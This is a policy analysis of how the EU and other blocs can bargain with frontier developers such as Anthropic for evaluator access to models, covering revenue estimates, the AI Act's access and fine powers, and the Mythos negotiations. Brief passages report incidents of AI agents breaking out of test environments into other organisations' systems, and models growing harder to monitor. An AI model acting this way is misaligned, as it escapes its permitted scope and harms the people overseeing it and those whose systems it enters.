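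Office locations are also some evidence of where developers expect growth, though companies choose them for tax, recruitment and closeness to regulators too. Anthropic has six offices in Europe, but those in London and Zurich are outside the EU. Its general manager for all of ASEAN works from its Singapore office, so the company treats Southeast Asia as one territory, at least for sales.

V is hard to measure because regional sales figures could understate the revenue at stake. Anthropic made 48 per cent of its first-half sales through the marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and many of its customers build Claude into software that they sell on. If an American software firm serves clients in Germany, its payments to Anthropic may well count as American revenue, but an EU ban on Claude would reduce those payments too.

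### A rough value for V

With these reservations, we can estimate V for Anthropic. Its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35bn. If the American share was still nearly two-thirds, customers elsewhere paid about $12bn. We assume they paid in proportion to their countries' GDP, leaving out China and Russia, where Anthropic does not sell.

| Bloc | Estimated annual revenue | Share of Anthropic's total |
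|---|---|---|
| European Union | $3.8bn | 11% |
| ASEAN | $0.8bn | 2% |
| African Union | $0.5bn | 1.6% |

The estimate for Africa is almost certainly too high, because Nigerians use Claude so little. The estimate for ASEAN depends heavily on Singapore. The European estimate could be too high or too low, but the EU's share can't exceed about a third of Anthropic's revenue, which is the share that comes from all sales abroad. On the central estimate, Anthropic's five largest customers bring in more than twice as much revenue as the entire EU.

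ASEAN and the African Union together account for less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company could therefore lose more revenue by fully enforcing its rules than by leaving both regions.

Still, these amounts are not small compared with what an evaluation might cost. If access costs a developer $50m, as in the invented example of the ten states, a threat to cut off all African revenue would succeed if the developer saw a one-in-ten chance of it being carried out. For a European threat, a chance of little more than one in a hundred would be enough. The real cost of access is unknown and may be much higher. But if $50m is anywhere near right, developers' doubts that a bloc would act limit its bargaining power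 more than the size of its market does.

A small state has much less leverage on its own. By the same method, an economy of $20bn, roughly the size of Botswana's, is worth about $4m a year to Anthropic, which is what the company took in every hour. A threat to withdraw that $4m would not justify a $50m concession, even if the developer were certain that the state would follow through.

These figures cover present sales, but developers also consider future ones. A region whose spending grows ninefold in a year is worth more to a developer than its current revenue, and a developer that leaves a young market may return to find that a rival has become the standard there. Africa's leverage depends more on these future sales than on what Anthropic earns there now. A government can use that leverage only if the developer believes that the market will grow and that the government could keep the developer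 out of it.

### Products that came late to Europe

Developers have previously stayed out of the EU or entered it late, and those cases give some idea of how much they value its market. Most of the cases involve data protection or competition law, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025.

Google opened Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in 180 countries in May 2023, but nowhere in the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google then supplied more and launched in the EU that July. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Italy won these changes alone, but regulators in other member states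 had begun to look into ChatGPT too, and OpenAI may have feared that the ban would spread.

Claude took longer to reach the EU. Anthropic opened its website to the American and British public in July 2023 and to 95 countries in October, but to none in the EU until May 2024. European privacy law cannot fully explain the delay, because ChatGPT was on sale in the EU throughout, under the same law. Anthropic's revenue was only $41m in 2023, so the fixed cost of preparing for European regulators would have taken a much larger share of its budget than it would today. Eighteen months after the European launch, Anthropic called the region its fastest-growing.

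In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the EU because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. The law requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. The features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after American ones. Apple continued to withhold some other functions, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac.

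Meta kept its models out of the EU the longest. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, gave no rights in the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. The Llama 4 models of April 2025 carried the same exclusion. Meta did bring its AI assistant to Europe in March 2025, at first for text only.

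The exclusion cost Meta little because it gave the models away and made its European money from advertising, which it kept selling. V was close to zero for that product, even though Europe provided over a fifth of the company's revenue. The exclusion also left testing bodies based in the EU without a licence to use these open-weight models, while those in London or Singapore had one.

In all the other cases the company came back, after a delay of one to ten months. Developers evidently value the EU market too much to give it up for good, but they don't have to launch there on the first day. This makes it harder for evaluators to get access before release, because a developer can avoid an early confrontation by launching elsewhere first. European users may then blame their own regulators for the delay.

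### Countries left off the list

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. Neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, because of sanctions, security or company policy. Other countries have been left out for less obvious reasons. Vietnam, with about 100 million people, did not officially get ChatGPT until late 2023, a year after its launch, and the Democratic Republic of Congo waited longer for Claude.

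A country may be missing from a developer's list of supported countries because its rules are too costly or because its market is too small, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Entering any new country has fixed costs, such as checking taxes, payments and sanctions, and testing safeguards in local languages. Suppose these come to $2m a year. A country that would bring in $1m stays off the list even if it has no AI law. One that would bring in $500m stays off only if its rules add hundreds of millions in costs or threaten the product itself. Low commercial interest is therefore the more likely explanation when a small, lightly regulated country is missing, while regulatory cost is more likely when the market is large.

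Rivals' behaviour helps to show whether regulation or something else is keeping a company out of a market. If a competitor sells a similar product under the same law, as OpenAI did in the EU while Claude was unavailable there, the law has not made the business impossible. Changes shortly before a company enters are also evidence. Google launched Bard in the EU once it had answered the Irish regulator's questions, which points to regulation. A company that enters after local demand has grown, with the law unchanged, was probably waiting for customers. Companies' own explanations deserve some caution, because a developer that is short of staff or wants a law softened has reason to blame the regulator.

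A large bloc whose rules keep products out can bargain by offering to clarify or relax those rules in return for access. A small state that developers have ignored has no such concession to make, and a new duty to admit evaluators would give developers another reason to stay away. It can become more attractive only by bringing in more business, alone or with its neighbours.

Developers have also given up sizeable revenue when they thought they had good reason. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $5bn, so it was accepting a loss of several per cent on national security grounds. ASEAN and the African Union together represent about the same share on the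 estimate above. If Anthropic saw an evaluator's request as a comparable security risk, for instance because a helpful-only model might leak, the two blocs' combined market might not be enough to persuade it to agree.

### When computing capacity is scarce

So far V has stood for revenue, but a developer that loses customers also stops paying to serve them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. On the estimate above, EU customers paid it about $1.8bn that quarter. If they accounted for a proportional share of the computing bill, losing them would have freed capacity worth about $1bn, for a net cost to Anthropic of $0.8bn. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller, because part of the bill pays for training new models and would not shrink with the number of customers.

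The loss is smaller still if other customers are waiting. In the third quarter, Anthropic obtained $5bn of its computing through short-term deals that cost significantly more than multi-year contracts (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*). Those deals did much to turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974m into a third-quarter loss of $567m (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company paying a premium for extra capacity could respond to a European ban by moving existing capacity to customers elsewhere and buying less at the high price. Demand was growing fast enough to absorb that capacity, as revenue rose by $5.4bn between the two quarters, three times what the EU is estimated to have paid in the third.

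However, capacity seems to have been available, though expensive. Anthropic also told investors that price cuts had lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600m, and it would have had little reason to cut prices if it had more customers than it could serve. Its growth slowed too, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which means a lost market would take longer to replace.

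Europe will probably have a stronger position later because of Anthropic's long-term contracts. By November the company had committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within twelve months. Some of this is flexible, such as the lease of computing power from SpaceX, which Anthropic can cancel from 2027 at 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. But it must pay for much of the rest whether or not it has customers to use it. Once that capacity is running, Anthropic would be paying for idle machines if it lost its European customers, and the saving of 58 cents on the dollar would largely disappear. Delays or future US export controls on chips could postpone this. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such controls could "constrain our international expansion", IANS reported.

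The stock market may add to the pressure. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, in an offering that brings it about $79bn before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That is enough cash to survive a dispute without any one region's revenue, but the company now has a share price that could fall. Sacra values the company at $1.5tn. If investors cut that value in proportion to the estimated loss of EU revenue, it would fall by about $160bn, many times a year's European sales. The founders can disregard some of this pressure because they keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, but employees paid in shares would find it harder to do so.

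## The EU AI Act's power to demand access to models

The European Union can legally demand access to a frontier model for testing, while most governments have to persuade the developer to agree. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, including by fining a company that refuses to open a model to its evaluators. The Commission acts for all 27 member states through its AI Office. These rules give no member state an access power of its own, so a developer can't remove the threat of a fine by making a separate deal with one national government.

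The Act puts two levels of duty on developers, which it calls "providers". Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission explained in 2025 that it can also designate other models on grounds such as their test results or number of users.

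### From questions to withdrawal

The Commission normally starts by requesting information. *Article 91* of the Act lets it request the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge whether a provider is meeting its duties without reliable information.

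*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model on two grounds. It may test for compliance if the answers to its questions were not enough to judge this. It may also investigate a possible systemic risk without first requesting information, particularly after the Scientific Panel has issued a formal warning (a "qualified alert"). The AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but doesn't need their unanimous consent. The Commission may then test the model itself or appoint outside experts, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

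Article 92 does not specify how deep this access can go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and alter its internal state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed for the interface, and the provider may not hamper the tests with technical limits. If the evaluation has to stay confidential, the Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators are trying.

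As written, this power allows more access than the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues describe, and more than OpenAI's private assessors received in November. But the access has to suit the evaluation's purpose, so a test of how easily users can jailbreak a chatbot would hardly justify demanding the model's weights.

The rules on outside experts may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. METR and Apollo Research work inside OpenAI under such a contract. Providers can also raise concerns about an expert's independence. The Commission can avoid an open call by choosing members of the Scientific Panel directly, but they may have less practice at testing frontier models.

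Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation. It can also ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article requires only that this last measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission might argue that it can seek withdrawal without testing the model first. If the provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

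### What a refusal would cost

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers, fails to comply with a measure the Commission has requested, or fails to give access for an evaluation. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. The €15m figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500m. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

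Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59bn, so the largest fine it could have faced in 2026 was about $138m. That is less than 4 per cent of its annual EU revenue, estimated above at $3.8bn. Losing the EU market would cost it about $1.6bn a year after savings on computing, nearly twelve times as much as the fine.

The difference will shrink quickly. From January 2027 the Commission can base a fine on 2026 revenue, which will be about $50bn if the fourth quarter merely matches the third. The maximum fine would then rise to about $1.5bn, close to the net value of a year's EU sales on the same estimate.

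In the bargaining model, a fine adds a term to the developer's cost of refusing. The developer now grants access if

*pV + qF + S > C*

F is the fine and q is the chance that the Commission imposes it after a refusal. If access costs the developer $50m, as in the invented example of the ten states, the maximum fine alone makes refusal more expensive on average than access when q is above 36 per cent in 2026, or about 3 per cent in 2027. The actual fine might be well below the maximum, because it has to be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence.

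Paying a fine doesn't give the evaluators access, however. Anthropic's investors value the company at around a thousand times next year's maximum fine, and a company that feared the theft of its weights might prefer to pay. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would add up for as long as the provider refused, but the only penalty it expressly authorises is a fine. Articles 91 to 93 also don't let officials enter a provider's premises to examine a model. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, the AI Office can inspect some AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. But most of what an evaluator would want to see is held by developers in the United States.

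Even the Commission's power to remove a model from the EU market depends on the fine. Article 93 allows it to "request" withdrawal, and if the provider ignores the request, the penalty in Article 101 is the same capped fine. On these figures, Anthropic would have lost less in 2026 by paying $138m than by leaving the EU. It probably couldn't have continued as before, since banks and cloud companies would hesitate to use a model that the Commission had asked it to withdraw, and further fines might have followed.

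### The Code of Practice

Under the AI Act's Code of Practice, developers choose their own outside evaluators. Independent experts drafted the Code, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified outsiders test models with systemic risk before release, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. After release, they commit to giving a number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules and publish what they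 find.

But the Code does not give any government body the right to evaluate models. A signatory can meet its commitments by working with a private American organisation, in which case a national agency in Germany or Poland gains from the Code only what that organisation publishes.

The signatories to the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it can't point to the Code to show that it meets them. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which could help a company that has largely kept them or hurt one that has broken them.

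It is less clear whether the Act itself requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts. But Article 55, which sets out the duties for such models, requires evaluation and adversarial testing and does not mention outsiders. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that thorough internal tests are enough.

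### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published about the requests that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

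More than thirty companies received requests. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about twenty had to answer questions about copyright and training data. In October she said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

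The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how they monitor them after release, and how much access they give to external evaluators. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how external evaluation should work. It was therefore already trying to improve the access developers give to the evaluators they choose, though it had not publicly asked for access for itself.

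It isn't clear how much pressure the first requests put on companies. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a "simple" request when it concerns AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such exception for models. Euractiv describes a milder practice, in which the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered before considering a fine. The companies replied, so the Commission hasn't had to show which reading it would enforce.

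On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

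The Commission had apparently not opened an Article 92 evaluation by late November. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possible next step. An open letter that Uuk reported on 24 November still urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it.

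The signatories of the open letter, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about themselves. The AI Office has begun building that capacity. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But it works more slowly than the companies it supervises. Eleven weeks after the first requests, it was still analysing the answers, and Anthropic had since released Fable 5.1.

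American pressure may be another reason for caution. When the Commission fined Google €890m under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By that measure, the Commission has until early February 2027 to show that it will do more than ask questions.

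### Models that are not on the market

The biggest gap in the Commission's powers is over models that developers haven't released in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use as part of its business, whether or not it charges. Until then, the power to demand access does not seem to apply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 contains no such rule.

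The gap covers the weeks before release, when testing is most useful, and any model that a company uses only internally. A developer could also release a model in the United States but not in Europe, as Meta did with some versions of Llama, and would not have to give the Commission access to it. Restricted releases are harder to classify. A developer that supplies a model to even a few chosen companies in the EU may well have placed it on the market.

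The July incident at Hugging Face led to an open dispute over whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts say it doesn't cover them at all. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to the outlet, this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

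The critics seem to have the stronger argument on the wording. An agent that breaks into a company's servers causes harm in the EU, but the definition depends on supply, and the agent's developer has not supplied anyone with a product. The Commission has a stronger case if the agents run on a model already on sale in Europe, because further testing doesn't take the model off the market. It can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to address risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. That would help the Commission ask about a released model's development, but it does little for an evaluator who wants to examine the next model.

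The July regulation does give the Commission one way to act before a release. In an urgent case, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, but it's hard to see how a provider could break rules that don't yet apply to its model, unless the offence concerns another model already on sale. A company might also challenge the measure because the Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act that let it set the procedure for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures.

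The threat to block a release could still help in a negotiation, because a developer that wants to launch in Europe soon has reason to show its test results early. The threat is much weaker against a developer with no plans to launch. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained access to Claude Mythos by negotiation.

### Comparable powers elsewhere

None of the nineteen countries that Schwab and colleagues compared with the EU has an equivalent power to demand access to models, and the comparison included no other bloc. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas the comparison covers, from assessing risks to reporting incidents, but only five have more than one in each.

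Most of the laws that bind companies were written for other purposes. About three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before governments began to treat it as a separate subject. Prohibitions address how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as they address what the system can do. An authority enforcing a ban on a particular use usually has to wait for harm and has no particular reason to ask for a model's weights.

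Some of this may change, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Regulators can also act under older laws. Italy used data protection law to win changes from OpenAI in 2023, and a regulator with general inspection powers might try to examine a model without any AI law. The mapping records duties specific to general-purpose AI, so it could miss such powers. It also leaves out the United States and China, which can regulate frontier developers where they build their models.

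Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out to test, doubts that even the EU's power will matter much. He considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and thinks that countries without such companies should focus on how people and businesses use AI models. Nothing the Commission has done since August disproves his view, but too little time has passed to confirm it.

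The size of a country's market limits how large a fine it can credibly threaten, even if its law bases the fine on a company's worldwide turnover. If Botswana copied Articles 91 to 101, it could threaten Anthropic with the same $138m fine as the EU. But Anthropic earns only about $4m a year in an economy of that size, so it would sooner stop selling there than risk the fine. Leaving the EU would mean giving up $3.8bn a year. On the same estimates, Anthropic's yearly revenue from either ASEAN or the African Union is larger than the 2026 maximum fine but smaller than the $1.5bn it could face in 2027.

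## The EU's negotiation for access to Claude Mythos, April to September 2026

In the spring of 2026, the Commission could not yet use its new power to demand access to frontier models, so it had to ask Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it most wanted to see. Anthropic had kept the model off general sale because of its hacking capabilities. The resulting talks are probably the clearest example so far of a bloc bargaining with a developer.

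### The restricted release and the first refusals

In early April Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners, including the US government, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. Most were American companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. They used it under Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers had anything as capable. UK AISI also tested the model, but no organisation based in the EU received it, as Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos model to bolster bloc’s cybersecurity* noted. European banks and governments run much of the same software, but their security agencies could not see what the partners were finding.

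The Commission asked for access for weeks without getting it. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had also demanded access. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, asking for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to the model.

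A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined because of the short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the committee that talks had not produced access and that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August. According to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

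Anthropic said it was cautious because a model so good at finding security flaws could do great harm in the wrong hands. It had other reasons to hesitate. Schaefer reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. Anthropic had already clashed with the US government over military uses of its models and missed out on a deal to supply AI for classified networks. A second dispute, over access for European officials, could have hurt the company further.

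The quality of the evaluators may also have mattered. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be trying to admit only the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office an "unknown quantity" and contrasted it with UK AISI's record. On this account, the Commission offered a low S in the bargaining model (the value of the evaluator's work) and threatened a high C (the burden of granting access). Some AI Office officials seem to have shared part of this concern, since LaCasse cites a Politico report that they considered the office understaffed.

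European politicians were more worried about who controlled access. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it was allowed to see. Others thought the lack of access mattered less. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already fixing their software with less advanced models. Commission official Despina Spanou urged governments to implement existing cybersecurity law and not to treat the whole problem as being about Mythos.

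### OpenAI's offer and the visit to San Francisco

While the Commission was waiting for Anthropic, OpenAI offered it an alternative. On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security teams (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). On 11 May, it said it would offer the AI Office both that model and the general GPT-5.5 (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, 2026). The offer also covered European companies, governments and cybersecurity authorities (Quartz, 2026), and included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers.

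George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, used the announcement to criticise developers who decide alone what is safe. Regnier welcomed the offer and said the talks with Anthropic were at a different stage. Reports at the time differed on whether the AI Office already had access or was still in talks, so it isn't clear when it could first use the models.

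OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a plausible substitute for Mythos in defensive work. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* cited UK AISI's tests to suggest that European institutions could now protect themselves as well with it as with Mythos. Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were among the companies already using GPT-5.5. The EU also had the beginnings of a domestic alternative. BNP Paribas was working with the French developer Mistral AI to prepare for models of this kind, although Mistral was well behind the American companies.

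Commission officials then went to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) put the visit on Thursday 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* put the meeting on 29 May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

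Others besides the EU benefited. At about the same time, Anthropic was adding roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Digital Today, citing the *Financial Times*, names NATO, Samsung Electronics and the American software company Okta among the newcomers. Its list of added countries includes seven EU members, along with India, Japan and New Zealand.

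### From an offer to working access

ENISA could not yet use Mythos in early June, although several reports treated its access as settled. An ENISA spokesperson said of the access, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who called this the priority. The two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

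Both points concern confidentiality. When an agency sends software to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see the code and the flaws the model finds. A European agency that used Mythos on government systems could have revealed those systems' weaknesses to an American company. Anthropic had to be sure that nobody could steal or misuse ENISA's account. The Next Web suggested that the two sides were also arguing about which systems ENISA could test and what it could tell member states, but neither side confirmed this.

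The US government interrupted the talks on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. ENISA and Anthropic still met on 18 June. They had arranged the meeting before the order and now had to discuss whether any form of access would satisfy the US government as well, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

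To critics, the order showed how weak the EU's position was. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary published by the Brussels think tank CEPS the day before the meeting, complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private company and that Washington could then end the process overnight. It proposed an AI Office able to evaluate models' dangerous hacking skills itself, without relying on what developers reported.

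Washington lifted the order on 30 June. The conditions include working with the US government on protocols for Mythos and future models, and the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify the talks (MLex, 2026, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*).

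A week later the European Commission proposed a more general solution in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It complained that developers often choose who gets such models by criteria they don't explain. It promised a "Blueprint" by the end of the year, with guidance on which European organisations should get access, how developers can provide it safely, and what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws it. The plan puts no new duties on developers, but it raises the possibility of member states buying access jointly, which would let them bargain with a promise of revenue as well as the threat of a fine.

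Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, to appear before the European Parliament's committee on 14 July instead of the policy chief the committee had invited. Greenberg welcomed the company's cooperation with the AI Office and ENISA, and said Anthropic was working with the US government on a framework that would give customers and governments more predictability. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe", according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

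The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first requests for information three weeks later. On 10 September, more than five months after the first restricted release, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, and attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

### What ENISA received

Regnier also confirmed that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released earlier that month. UK AISI did not get the new version either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had given it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The talks in June had been about the older Mythos Preview, so ENISA ended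 up with a newer model than Anthropic had first offered.

According to Techzine, ENISA got the model as one of about 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, and only for defensive use. This makes it more like a vetted customer than a regulator. It can use Mythos to look for flaws in European software and can learn a good deal about the model's hacking skills by doing so, but nothing public suggests that it may fine-tune the model or inspect its internals.

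Many of the terms are still unknown. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* observed. Other Glasswing members pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, but neither side has disclosed whether ENISA pays for Mythos 5. It is also unclear whether ENISA may publish its findings or share them with national agencies. If it can't share them, its access would do little to help a small member state.

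The power to demand access to models comes from Article 92 of the AI Act and belongs to the Commission, which did not say it had used this power. The Next Web is therefore wrong to treat ENISA's tests as an early example of regulators using Article 55. The Commission's Action Plan also separates testing how well models work as security tools from assessing the risks of the models themselves. ENISA will help run a platform for the first, due by the end of 2026, and a European evaluation capacity planned for 2027 will do the second.

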